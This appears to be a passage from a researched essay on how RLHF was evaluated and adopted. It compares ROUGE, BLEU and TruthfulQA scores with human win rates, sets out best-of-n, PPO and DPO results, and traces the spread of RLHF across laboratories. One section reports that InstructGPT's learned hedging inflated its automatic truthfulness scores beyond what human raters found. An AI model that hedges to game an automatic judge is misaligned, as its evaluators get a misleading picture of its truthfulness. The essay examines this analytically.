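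That is unsurprising, because more than 96% of the prompt data was in English. The team also told labelers to skip tasks they lacked the expertise to judge, although some used a translation service to judge simple instructions in other languages. A win rate collected this way is very weak evidence about translation quality. BLEU was useful here because it revealed a probable loss that the main human evaluation was not designed to find.

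### ROUGE and labelers on the same Reddit posts

The 2020 summarization study is a better test of the two measures, because Stiennon and colleagues computed ROUGE for the same kind of summaries that their labelers compared. At a sampling temperature of zero, which the human evaluations also used, the models trained with human feedback scored slightly lower on ROUGE than the supervised models, but labelers preferred the human-feedback models by a wide margin.

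The ROUGE ranking also depended on temperature, which controls how often a model picks a less probable word. At higher temperatures, the human-feedback models overtook the supervised ones. Reinforcement learning had probably made the human-feedback models assign more probability to the likeliest words, so random sampling lowered their scores less. Choshen and colleagues described this effect in translation. A researcher could therefore have reported either a gain or a loss in ROUGE from the same training by changing the temperature.

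On news articles, ROUGE and labeler ratings partly agreed. Both were higher for the human-feedback models than for the supervised models when all of them had learned only from Reddit. A 6.7-billion-parameter model with supervised training on news summaries had much higher ROUGE scores than the human-feedback model of the same size, but labelers gave the two similar average ratings, 5.40 and 5.25 out of 7. Length may explain part of the ROUGE gap. The news-trained model's summaries averaged 300 characters, close to the references' 314, while the human-feedback model's averaged 175 and so had fewer chances to match the reference.

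Stiennon and colleagues relied on ROUGE only to show that their supervised models were a serious baseline. The news-trained model scored 42.49 on ROUGE-1, slightly above the best published system of mid-2019. ROUGE was convenient because other teams had already published scores on it.

**Choosing between two summaries.** The team also tested how well ROUGE picks the better of two summaries of the same post. Both summaries came from the same model, so differences between models could not affect the result. The table shows how often each method agreed with a labeler's choice. Guessing would agree 50% of the time.

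| Model that wrote both summaries | ROUGE | Another labeler | 6.7B reward model | Picking the longer one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised, Reddit | 57.7% | 68.6% | 70.8% | 54.4% |
| 6.7B supervised, Reddit | 56.9% | 70.8% | 69.7% | 56.9% |
| 6.7B human feedback, Reddit | 49.9% | 60.4% | 62.3% | 55.8% |
| 6.7B supervised, news | 55.2% | 66.9% | 66.5% | 62.4% |

On pairs of summaries from the best Reddit model, ROUGE did no better than chance at predicting which summary labelers preferred. Stiennon and colleagues conclude that ROUGE stops being a good measure of quality as models improve. But labelers also agreed with each other less often on these pairs, so part of the decline must come from the summaries being harder to tell apart.

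A rough calculation separates the two effects. On the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model's summaries, ROUGE agreed with labelers 6.9 points more often than guessing would, and another labeler agreed 20.8 points more often, so ROUGE had about a third of a labeler's advantage. If it had kept that share on the human-feedback model's summaries, it would have agreed with labelers about 53.5% of the time. It actually agreed 49.9% of the time, with a standard error of 2.1 points, so the evidence that ROUGE itself got worse is only suggestive. The evidence that it was weak to begin with is much stronger. On news, picking the longer summary matched labelers' choices more often than ROUGE did.

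The reward model agreed with labelers about as often as labelers agreed with each other. Training on the labelers' own choices gave it an advantage on Reddit posts, but it did equally well on news summaries, for which it had seen no comparisons. It was also sensitive to differences in meaning that word counts don't measure. When the researchers reversed the roles of the people in a summary, which changes its meaning but few of its words, the reward model scored the original higher about 97% of the time.

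ROUGE was a weak baseline, however. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, points out that the 2020 study did not test the newer automatic metrics that compare meaning instead of wording. BLEURT, which Shu and colleagues used as a reward, came out the same year. The results are therefore evidence against word-overlap metrics, but they don't show how a better automatic metric would have ranked the models.

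Another experiment compared ROUGE and the reward model's score as targets for best-of-*n* selection. The 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model wrote up to 2,048 summaries of a post, and a program kept the one with the highest ROUGE or the one with the highest reward. Selection by ROUGE had extra information, because it used the human-written summary and the reward model doesn't. Labelers' preference for the summaries selected by ROUGE still peaked at a smaller *n*, and at a much lower level, than their preference for those selected by a reward model.

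The summaries all came from one model trained without reinforcement learning, so only the choice of score can explain the difference. This is the study's cleanest evidence that ROUGE is a poor target, although here too the reward models were trained on the labelers' choices.

### An automatic score that was too generous

Automatic scores can also overstate what reinforcement learning achieved. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. An answer counts as truthful if it contains nothing false, so "I have no comment" is truthful but not informative. The benchmark's automatic judges are versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned to predict human ratings of truthfulness and informativeness. On answers from model families left out of their training, the judges matched human truthfulness ratings about 90%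 of the time.

In the InstructGPT study, they gave these results for the 175-billion-parameter models:

| Model | Truthful | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4% | 25.1% |
| SFT | 51.5% | 27.1% |
| PPO | 75.5% | 75.2% |
| InstructGPT | 71.2% | 68.9% |

Evans, Lin and Hilton, who released TruthfulQA in 2021, had people rate a random subset of InstructGPT's answers and got lower scores than the automatic judges had given. They suggest two reasons. InstructGPT often hedged, for example by writing that it is difficult to say definitively whether something is true, and hedged answers in the judges' training data tended to be truthful. InstructGPT's answers were also long and usually mentioned some relevant facts, which may have raised the informativeness score even when the answer didn't assert them.

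The hedging may have come from the preference training. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to reward answers that express uncertainty, and they suspect that the reward model learned to do the same. If so, the training made InstructGPT hedge more, which raised its automatic score whether or not a given answer was true.

Ouyang and colleagues wrote in their preprint that InstructGPT gives truthful and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3. They changed this to "more often" in the published version, where they thank Evans and Lin for pointing out that the automatic scores overstated the gains. By human ratings, the improvement was small but statistically significant for most of the RL models. The smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size.

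Other researchers at OpenAI had avoided the problem a month before the InstructGPT announcement. Nakano and colleagues used the automatic score for GPT-3 but had people rate WebGPT's answers, which were unlike those the score was built for.

TruthfulQA also has a multiple-choice version, which needs no judge because each question has one correct option. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) reports that accuracy on this version fell by an average of 25% after RLHF, and that most of the drop came from the SFT step. The paper tested different models from OpenAI's, so the two results don't contradict each other, but the drop is a reason not to treat one TruthfulQA score as a general measure of truthfulness.

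In other cases, automatic and human scores agreed. Ouyang and colleagues measured toxic language with human labelers and with the Perspective API, a program that scores text for toxicity. By both measures, InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, and about the same when it did not. But being less toxic did not always make a model more popular. Labelers rated the SFT model the least toxic of all and liked its outputs least, possibly because it wrote very short or broken replies.

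### Why training on preferences raises win rates

The theorem by Zhang and Ranganath about win rates also gives a mathematical reason to expect high ones from models trained on preferences. Stated exactly, its two conditions are:

- **Preference-consistency.** Take a single prompt *x*, a single output *y* and a single competing output *y′*. The score must equal *h*(*P*), where *P* is the probability that judges prefer *y* to *y′* and *h* is a function that always rises with *P*.
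- **Prevalence-consistency.** If a model behaves like one model 80% of the time and like another 20% of the time, its score must be 80% of the one's score plus 20% of the other's. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of competitors.

The proof that only a form of win rate meets both is short in outline. Any model is a mixture of fixed outputs, each weighted by how often the model produces it, and the same goes for the prompts and the competitor. By prevalence-consistency, the total score must therefore be a weighted average of the scores for single combinations of prompt, output and competing output. By preference-consistency, each of those scores is *h*(*P*). The evaluation must then be

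$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[\,h\big(P(y \text{ preferred to } y' \mid x)\big)\big]$$

which is the ordinary win rate if *h* leaves the probability unchanged.

Average ROUGE meets the prevalence condition because it averages scores over prompts and outputs. It fails the preference condition because a change that judges dislike can raise an output's ROUGE score. BLEU fails both, because it pools the n-gram counts of a whole test set and takes a geometric mean instead of averaging scores for single outputs.

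RLHF, on the other hand, maximizes a quantity of the required form. Under the Bradley-Terry model, *P* depends only on the difference between the two outputs' rewards. Let *h* be the logarithm of the odds, log(*P*/(1−*P*)). Then *h*(*P*) is exactly that difference, and its average is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[h(P)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y')\big]$$

Training doesn't change the competitor's average reward, so any increase in the model's average reward raises this version of the win rate by the same amount. If judges' preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the model that maximizes this version also maximizes the ordinary win rate against any competitor. The KL penalty reduces some of this gain. The argument also depends on the reward model predicting preferences correctly, which it does only approximately.

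Supervised fine-tuning instead trains a model to make the example texts more probable. A model can get better at this without people preferring its outputs more, or the reverse. Ouyang and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models began to overfit after one pass through the training data, as measured by how well they predicted held-out examples. They still trained the models for 16 passes, because further passes improved both reward model scores and human ratings.

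Even a model that imitates only the outputs that won comparisons does not reach the highest possible win rate. Suppose that for some prompt a model writes answer A half the time and answer B half the time, and everyone prefers A. If we draw two of its answers at random and keep the winner, we keep B only if both are B, which happens a quarter of the time. A model that imitates the winners will therefore write A 75% of the time. Counting ties as half a win, it beats the original model 62.5% of the time, while a model that always wrote A would win 75% of the time.

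Zhang and Ranganath prove a general formula for this case. A model that perfectly imitates the winners has a win rate over the original model of

$$\frac{1}{2} + 2\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\text{Var}_y\big[\,\bar{P}(x,y)\,\big]$$

where $\bar{P}(x,y)$ is the probability that judges prefer output *y* to a random output of the original model. In the example, that probability is 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, so the variance is 0.0625 and the formula again gives 62.5%. The gain depends on how much the original model's outputs differ in popularity. If people like them all equally, there is nothing to gain by selecting the winners. InstructGPT's SFT model did not have even this much information about preferences, since it learned from demonstrations that labelers had written, without any comparisons between outputs.

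A method trained on preferences has an advantage when preferences are the test, as methods trained on the older measures did when tested on those. Google's RL training in 2016 raised BLEU, and Paulus and colleagues raised ROUGE by training on ROUGE alone, but readers liked the results no better. Win rates are still better evidence than these scores because people's opinions are closer to the purpose of a summary or an answer than word overlap is. The theorem can't establish that, because it assumes that an evaluation should follow the judges' preferences. Someone who needs accurate translations can reasonably reject that assumption.

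The advantage is also less reliable in practice than in theory. Zhang and Ranganath trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on two public datasets and used another trained model for both the preferences and the final verdicts. Depending on the strength of the KL penalty, RLHF's win rate over the starting model ranged from 55% to 70% on one dataset and from 58% to 67% on the other. On the dataset where they directly compared theory with experiment, RLHF fell well short of its predicted win rate, while SFT on preferred outputs performed about as predicted.

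Replacing the learned reward with the judge's exact preferences did not help, so errors in the reward model were not the main cause. Across all the versions they tried, the reduction in loss during training predicted the final win rate better than the choice of objective did. They conclude that RLHF has the better target but is harder to optimize.

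## How much of the advantage belongs to reinforcement learning itself?

InstructGPT won 73.4% of its comparisons with the largest SFT model, but PPO was only one difference between them. InstructGPT also learned from labelers' comparisons, which weren't used to train the SFT model, through a reward model that could score any output. Labelers may also have preferred its answers because they were longer or more agreeable. A higher win rate can therefore come from better data, the learned reward, the RL algorithm or a change in style, and the win rate alone isn't enough to separate these effects.

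Measuring what the algorithm adds requires keeping the data and the reward the same. Best-of-n makes this possible because it can use the same reward model as PPO while leaving the language model unchanged.

### Winning without any further training

With a perfect scorer and no ties, the best of *n* outputs from a model beats a new output from the same model *n*/(*n*+1) of the time, or 80% when *n* is four.

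Human judges are less consistent than a perfect scorer. The agreement rates in the 2020 summarization study suggested that a judge picks the better of two summaries about 84% of the time. If such judges compared the best of four summaries with a single fresh one, the best-of-four summary would win

$$0.8 \times 0.84 + 0.2 \times 0.16 \approx 70\%$$

of the time. That is as high as many of the headline win rates from 2020 to 2022, yet here a model is competing with itself. The calculation assumes a perfect scorer, so a real reward model would do worse, but it shows that a large win rate doesn't require RL.

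### Best-of-n and PPO in the original studies

In an appendix, Stiennon and colleagues compare best-of-n with PPO. Average reward can be raised by drawing more samples in best-of-n or by weakening the KL penalty in PPO. At any given average reward, labelers judged the summaries from both methods to be of similar quality. The paper reports this result in one sentence without the data, so its precision is unknown.

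PPO moved much further from the supervised model than best-of-512 did to reach the same quality. The final 1.3-billion-parameter PPO model had a divergence of 18 from the supervised model, while best-of-512 from that supervised model has a divergence of at most 5.2. PPO takes less compute to use, because it generates only one summary for each one a reader sees, instead of 512. But it also needs compute for training, which took about 320 GPU-days for the 6.7-billion-parameter model.

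In WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues compared several versions of their largest model with the version that only imitated human demonstrations. Labelers preferred best-of-64 to imitation alone 68% of the time, and the RL model to imitation alone 58% of the time. Applying best-of-64 to the RL model's answers was hardly better than applying it to the imitation model's.

Some of the likely reasons are specific to browsing the web. A model that makes 64 attempts can visit many more pages and choose between the answers afterwards. Nakano and colleagues also suspected that the reward model was less reliable on the RL model's answers, because it had trained mostly on answers from imitation and best-of-n models. RL also made the model's answers less varied, which leaves best-of-n fewer distinct answers to choose from.

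A poorly tuned baseline can also exaggerate the benefit of RL. Nakano and colleagues tuned the imitation model's sampling temperature and the number of passes over its training data, and this alone closed much of the gap they had first seen between imitation and RL.

### The missing baseline

Neither of these comparisons tests whether preferences are a better use of labelers' time than demonstrations. In the 2020 study, the supervised models learned only from Reddit users' summaries, while the human-feedback models also learned from tens of thousands of judgments by trained labelers. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair comparison would have required labelers to spend a similar amount of time writing good summaries for supervised training. They left it out because it was too expensive. Collecting the judgments alone had taken thousands of hours.

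The models with win rates of 61% and 43% therefore differ in training data as well as training method. Differences in length explain about a third of the gap between the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised and human-feedback models. The rest could come from the use of preferences or from better data.

InstructGPT's SFT baseline was fairer because labelers had written its demonstrations. But the RL model was trained on both those demonstrations and the comparisons, so it still benefited from more labeling.

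### AlpacaFarm

By 2023, researchers outside the large laboratories had a reason to doubt that RL mattered. Only one of OpenAI's publicly available instruction-following models, text-davinci-003, had used PPO, and its predecessor already worked very well. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared several training methods using the same starting model and the same preferences.

They first fine-tuned LLaMA, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on 10,000 example answers. Crowdworkers then compared pairs of its outputs for another 10,000 instructions. Each method used these comparisons in its own way, and crowdworkers judged the results on 805 instructions, with text-davinci-003 as the baseline:

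| Method | Human win rate |
|---|---|
| LLaMA without fine-tuning | 6.5% |
| SFT on 10,000 examples | 44.3% |
| SFT on 52,000 examples | 40.7% |
| SFT, then more SFT on preferred outputs | 37.9% |
| SFT, then imitation of best-of-n outputs | 45.7% |
| SFT with best-of-1024 | 50.7% |
| SFT, then PPO | 55.1% |

Most of the improvement came from the first 10,000 examples, before any method had used preferences. Increasing the number of examples to 52,000 didn't help. That comparison is the closest thing here to the baseline missing from the 2020 study, but it isn't a full substitute because the extra examples were similar to the first ones, not better.

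Further SFT on the winning outputs from the comparisons made the model worse, although Zhang and Ranganath's theory predicts a small gain from imitating winners. Best-of-1024 used a reward model trained on the same comparisons and gained 6.4 points over SFT, so the learned reward provided a benefit that imitating the winners did not.

PPO gained another 4.4 points over best-of-1024. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 2.5 points if the errors are independent. The 4.4-point gain is therefore only weak evidence that PPO was better than selection. The evidence that PPO was better than SFT, which it led by 10.8 points, is much stronger. PPO also beat the model trained to imitate best-of-n outputs, which suggests that training a model to reproduce the benefit of selection is harder than one might expect.

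The ranking of PPO and best-of-1024 also depended on who gave the feedback. Dubois and colleagues repeated the experiment using GPT-4 with a single prompt, instead of crowdworkers, for both training and judging. Best-of-1024 then did far better than PPO. GPT-4's choices were much more consistent than people's, and the researchers think that inconsistent human choices make the reward model less accurate. An inaccurate reward model particularly hurts a method that searches 1,024 outputs for the highest score. With human feedback, best-of-16 did as well as best-of-1024.

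AlpacaFarm doesn't separate these gains from a change in length. The SFT model's answers averaged 278 characters, those from best-of-16 averaged 570, and PPO's averaged 637. (The paper gives the last figure in tokens, probably by mistake.) Lee and colleagues did adjust for length, and their results varied by dataset. People preferred a model trained with RLHF to its SFT baseline 73% of the time on Reddit summaries and 64% on helpful dialogue, and the advantage remained after the adjustment. On another preference dataset, collected at Stanford, neither human nor AI feedback gave a meaningful improvement after adjusting for length.

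Lee and colleagues got these results with REINFORCE instead of PPO. They also varied the source of the reward, and judges liked summaries from the model trained on an AI system's preferences and the model trained on people's preferences equally often.

### Learning from preferences without reinforcement learning

In 2023, a new method made it possible to train on comparisons without a separate reward model or RL. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the objective that RLHF maximizes, which is the reward minus the KL penalty. Mathematicians already knew the form of its exact solution:

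$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, usually the SFT model, and β is the strength of the KL penalty. The best possible model multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the reward. *Z*(*x*) rescales the results so they add up to 1. Computing *Z*(*x*) would mean summing over every possible response, so nobody can use this formula directly.

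Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids the problem by solving for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. *Z*(*x*) is the same for both responses, so it cancels. What remains is how much more or less probable each response has become since training began. Let *d*(*y*) be the logarithm of that change, so that *d*(*y*) is log 2 for a response whose probability has doubled. Putting the difference into the usual training loss for a reward model gives a loss for the language model itself:

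$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[d(y_w) - d(y_l)\big]\Big)$$

Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made the preferred response ten times more probable and the rejected one ten times less probable. The value passed to σ is then 0.1 × log 100, or 0.46, which gives a predicted 61% chance that the preferred response wins. Training raises this prediction for each stored comparison. In practice, training resembles SFT because the model doesn't have to generate any text.

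Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on the Reddit task, using OpenAI's comparisons and a 6-billion-parameter model. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO won 61% of comparisons with the reference summaries, and PPO won 57%. In a smaller human study, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of 272 responses. People preferred PPO's summaries to the SFT model's in 57% of 122 responses, a difference that could be due to chance. Training only on the preferred summaries gave no significant improvement over SFT, much as in AlpacaFarm.

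This PPO model may have been a weak baseline. For dialogue, the team found no prompt or temperature at which a publicly available PPO model beat an untuned model, so they used best-of-128 as a stand-in for PPO. DPO did at least as well as this stand-in. The result is good evidence that a model can learn from preferences without RL, but it does little to show that DPO is better than well-tuned PPO.

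AlpacaFarm also tested DPO, but only with language models simulating the judges. DPO and PPO both had a win rate of 46.8%. Dubois and colleagues write that methods that learn directly from pairs "do not perform well", which is true of the simpler methods they discuss but not of DPO.

### A better-tuned opponent

The next year, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, argued that earlier comparisons had underrated PPO. They also found a weakness in DPO's objective. Suppose that a model can give three responses, A, B and C, that the starting model never gives C, and that the only comparison in the data prefers A to B. DPO's loss reaches its minimum once the probability of B is zero, even if the probability taken from B goes to C. A model that gives A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time therefore minimizes the loss, although nobody has judged C. PPO can't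 reach that result, because its KL penalty becomes infinite for a response the starting model never gives.

For dialogue, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's public comparisons and used GPT-4 as the judge. They also tried iterative DPO, in which the model writes new responses, a reward model picks the winners, and DPO trains on the new pairs. Counting ties as half a win gives the last column:

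| Comparison | Win / tie / loss | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPO against SFT | 58 / 29 / 13 | 72.5% |
| Iterative DPO against SFT | 54 / 33 / 13 | 70.5% |
| DPO against SFT | 53 / 31 / 16 | 68.5% |
| PPO against DPO | 42 / 28 / 30 | 56% |
| PPO against iterative DPO | 36 / 36 / 28 | 54% |

PPO was the best method in this test, but DPO achieved about four-fifths of PPO's lead over SFT. Most of the advantage in this experiment therefore came from learning from preferences, and only a small part depended on PPO.

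Xu and colleagues needed several adjustments to get the best results from PPO, including much larger batches and a slowly updated reference model for the KL penalty. On introductory programming problems, an SFT model with 34 billion parameters solved 38.6% within five attempts. Basic PPO reduced this to 18.0%, while PPO with the adjustments raised it to 44.4%. On dialogue, the adjustments barely changed the scores from an independent reward model, and even basic PPO beat DPO. Poor tuning can therefore explain only some of the disagreement between studies.

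The clearest advantage for PPO came on harder programming contests, where it solved 22.4% of the problems, compared with 15.2% for SFT and none for DPO. The reward came from running the code against tests rather than from human preferences. This is good evidence that RL helps when a program can check the answer, but we can't infer much from it about win rates for summaries or open-ended requests.

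Ivison and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, varied the data, the reward model and the algorithm. A later review, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), reports that better preference data improved their results by 8%, compared with 2.5% for using PPO instead of DPO. These figures are a rough guide, since the benefit of better data depends on how bad the worse data was. The review recommends PPO when the comparisons cover too few kinds of response, and a simpler relative of DPO for most other users.

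### Fresh outputs and better data

Since then, a more useful distinction has been whether a model learns from its own recent outputs. PPO does this continually, whereas ordinary DPO uses a fixed set of comparisons that may include nothing like what the model now writes. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two controlled comparisons. Tang and colleagues (2024) found that the quality and coverage of the data did not fully explain the advantage of methods that use fresh outputs. Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) found that refreshing the outputs every few updates worked as well as refreshing them constantly, and much better than never refreshing them. Part of PPO's apparent advantage may therefore come from its use of fresh outputs, which iterative DPO shares.

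Tsai and colleagues also ran an iterative method of this kind, without a PPO version for comparison. Three rounds raised an 8-billion-parameter model's win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3%, after adjustment for length. In each round, GPT-4o rated the model's own answers alongside one that GPT-4o had written. In a separate test of the components, leaving out GPT-4o's answers lowered the score by between 6 and 10 points, as did each of two other changes. Varying the number of the model's own answers per prompt from one to seven changed the score by at most 2.1 points. The size of the gains is uncertain because these are single runs and GPT-4o was both the teacher and the final judge.

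Other recent experiments suggest that researchers have more to gain from the choice of data than from another variation on DPO. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) keeps DPO fixed and changes only the preference comparisons used for training. A smaller, carefully selected mixture beat larger datasets on a range of tests. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) instead trains one 8-billion-parameter model with different algorithms on the same preference comparisons. Every method beat the starting model. On one standard test, the paper's new algorithm had a win rate of 25.15% and DPO had 24.60%, a negligible difference, although the gap was 3.7 points on a harder test.

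The nearest later equivalent of the baseline OpenAI couldn't afford comes from research on AI feedback, where demonstrations are cheap. Tsai and colleagues report that Sharma and colleagues (2024) examined studies in which a weaker model had written the demonstrations and a stronger one had given the feedback, and found that this mismatch explained most of the apparent benefit of RL. Simply fine-tuning on answers written by GPT-4 did better than the full RL procedures.

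That finding may not carry over to human feedback, because people can often recognize a better answer than they could write. But it does show how much can depend on the quality of the demonstrations. The win rates of 2020 to 2022 showed that training on preferences beat the imitation models that laboratories compared it with, but they could not show whether it would beat imitation of equally expensive demonstrations or whether PPO was necessary.

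## Did win rates persuade laboratories to adopt reinforcement learning?

By the summer of 2023, RLHF had spread beyond OpenAI. Slides for a tutorial at ICML (2023), a machine learning conference, list four major products trained with it: OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Bard, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 2-Chat. The best-known win rates had come out earlier, in 2020 and 2022, but the timing alone doesn't show that they persuaded the laboratories.

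The dates and the participants' own accounts support the weaker claim that human evaluations influenced some of the laboratories' decisions. Good results with human judges probably helped persuade OpenAI to put more effort into RLHF, and a human comparison led Meta to spend its money on preferences instead of demonstrations. But OpenAI kept selling models trained without PPO for ten months after announcing that labelers preferred its PPO models to GPT-3. Meta had access to the same published win rates but made RLHF a priority only after ChatGPT appeared.

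### What OpenAI sold to its customers

In January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default for customers of its API, the service that lets other companies' software use its models. OpenAI said it wanted models that were safer, more helpful and better aligned with what users intend. As evidence, it reported first that labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, and then that InstructGPT made up facts less often and produced slightly less toxic text.

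Win rates were therefore central to the public case for the switch. However, some customers had been using InstructGPT models for a year by then. OpenAI had deployed an early version in January 2021, and VentureBeat reported that OpenAI piloted the models with selected customers that year. The early version was trained only on demonstrations. OpenAI thus began offering an instruction-following model trained without reinforcement learning before it had published the InstructGPT win rates.

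The models that became the default in 2022 weren't PPO models either. In a footnote to the announcement, OpenAI wrote that these models had learned from the same human feedback data by a "similar but slightly different" method. The index of models that OpenAI published for researchers late that year lists text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 under supervised fine-tuning. These two models had learned to imitate demonstrations written by people and model outputs that labelers had scored 7 out of 7.

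PPO arrived with text-davinci-003 in November 2022. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* calls it "a true reinforcement learning with human feedback (RLHF) model", in contrast to text-davinci-002. Scale supplied labelers to OpenAI, so it had a commercial interest in human feedback, but *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) gives the same history. The main events were:

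| Date | Event | Training after pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | OpenAI gives customers an early InstructGPT | Supervised, on demonstrations |
| January 2022 | InstructGPT becomes OpenAI's default | Supervised, on demonstrations and top-rated outputs |
| March to September 2022 | DeepMind and Anthropic publish papers on GopherCite, Anthropic's assistant and Sparrow | RLHF |
| November 28, 2022 | OpenAI releases text-davinci-003 | RLHF with PPO |
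| November 30, 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | RLHF |
| July 2023 | Meta releases Llama 2-Chat | RLHF, with PPO only in the last stage |

The win rates do not seem to have decided OpenAI's choice of method, since it did not sell the winning model soon afterwards. OpenAI did not explain in the announcement why it used supervised training instead. Supervised training may have been simpler to run, or it may have done nearly as well once the examples included top-rated outputs. A win rate for the deployed models against the PPO models would help to decide between these explanations, but OpenAI did not include one.

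The distinction between the two methods is also less clear than it seems. In a LessWrong discussion of RLHF's impact, commenters disagreed about whether training on a model's top-rated outputs counts as RL. Some of the top-rated outputs may have come from models trained with PPO, in which case the supervised models would have gained part of PPO's benefit by imitation.

For much of 2022, many researchers outside OpenAI believed that text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model. Its quality could therefore have encouraged other laboratories to try RL, even though OpenAI hadn't used RL to train it directly.

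### Researchers who were committed before the results

A rival explanation is that people worried about the safety of advanced AI had already chosen RLHF and would have pursued it whatever the early win rates were. Consistent with this, the work began before there were good results and continued after bad ones.

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 and later led the team, gives the fullest first-hand account in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023). He says he first wrote about the subject in 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people evaluate what it does and train it to do what they rate highly. He expected this to run into serious difficulties with more capable systems, and he wanted a working version so that researchers could study those difficulties and try to fix them.

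Most machine learning researchers Christiano spoke to before 2017 thought that training on expensive human judgments was impractical. He considered testing the idea with simulated feedback first, but his manager at OpenAI, Dario Amodei, convinced him that real human feedback would be more compelling. That first project, which did not involve language models, went surprisingly well. In mid-2017 he and his colleague Alec Radford built a language-model prototype, but it did not look promising enough to scale up.

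OpenAI continued anyway. Geoffrey Irving, who joined in mid-2017, started a larger team in 2018 to fine-tune language models on human feedback. That team produced the 2019 summarizer that mostly copied its source. OpenAI said it did that work to move safety techniques closer to systems that talk with people.

The summarizer's 96% win rate against human-written Reddit summaries worried the researchers and led them to rebuild their labeling process. This is evidence that a high win rate is not persuasive by itself.

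The work started because of commitment, but results seem to have affected how much OpenAI invested in it. Long Ouyang, InstructGPT's lead author, told Scale AI in 2022 that his team decided to put much more energy into RL after seeing early "signs of life". Christiano recalls that the team polished the method in the 2020 summarization study until it seemed "production-ready", and that some of them then began applying it to products, an effort Ryan Lowe came to lead.

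This is the best evidence that win rates influenced OpenAI, because the main result of the 2020 study was a win rate. But Christiano doesn't mention win rates in this part of his account, and reliable training would also have made the method look ready for use. Ouyang doesn't say in the quoted remarks whether the "signs of life" were human comparisons, reward model scores or better-looking samples.

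Ouyang also said that supervised learning was still a tool for his team, "just not the main one". Scale published his remark in November 2022, when OpenAI's default models were still supervised. He may have been describing the team's research rather than the products, but the remark shows that a participant's summary can mislead readers about what customers were using.

On the day of the InstructGPT announcement, Jan Leike, who had taken over the team from Christiano, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that to get what humans want, you have to get humans into the system. He was making a general argument for human feedback rather than citing a result, and his argument supports paying people to write demonstrations just as well as paying them to compare outputs.

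### Did larger models make RL practical?

Reinforcement learning had given small and unreliable gains in translation, so perhaps laboratories adopted it later because better pretrained models had made it easier. If so, the same method should fail on weak models and succeed on strong ones.

The failed prototype of 2017 fits the prediction. It used an LSTM, the kind of neural network that language models relied on before the transformer. By 2020, RLHF worked well on a summarizer with 1.3 billion parameters, and the smallest InstructGPT was the same size. RLHF therefore didn't need a very large model, though it may have needed a decent pretrained transformer. But Christiano reports that more ambitious methods, in which AI systems split a task into parts or help people with the judging, needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected.

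RLHF also required little computation compared with pretraining. OpenAI reported that training InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computation and data used in pretraining. It thought the process mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users struggled to bring out with a prompt.

Better pretrained models can explain why laboratories were able to use RL in 2022, but not why they would choose it over supervised fine-tuning, which also benefits from a better starting model. They may have influenced that choice indirectly by attracting RL specialists. Christiano says that John Schulman, lead author of the 2017 paper that introduced PPO, turned to language models because of GPT-3's success and would have done so even without RLHF.

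### Where former OpenAI researchers went

Published win rates were available to every laboratory at the same time, so if they were enough to persuade laboratories to adopt reinforcement learning, adoption should not have depended on who worked where. If the method instead spread through researchers who changed jobs, laboratories that hired from OpenAI should have used it first.

The record fits the second prediction better. Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and co-wrote the GopherCite and Sparrow papers. Amodei left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic. DeepMind published GopherCite less than two months after the InstructGPT announcement, and Anthropic published its assistant about three weeks later. Both projects involved hiring labelers and training large models, so they must have started before the announcement. The 2020 summarization results could still have influenced them.

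In 2022, Google and Meta described chatbots that had not been trained on comparisons between responses. That November, Meta released Galactica, a language model for science. Thomas Scialom, who worked on it and then led the work on Llama 2, said in Latent Space's 2024 podcast interview *Training Llama 2, 3 & 4* that his team had used neither instruction tuning nor RLHF on Galactica. When Galactica was released, the summarization win rates had been public for two years and the InstructGPT results for almost ten months.

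A commenter on Christiano's essay argues that Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused laboratory with its own RLHF pipeline before ChatGPT, and that it hardly counts as independent evidence because so many of the same people worked there.

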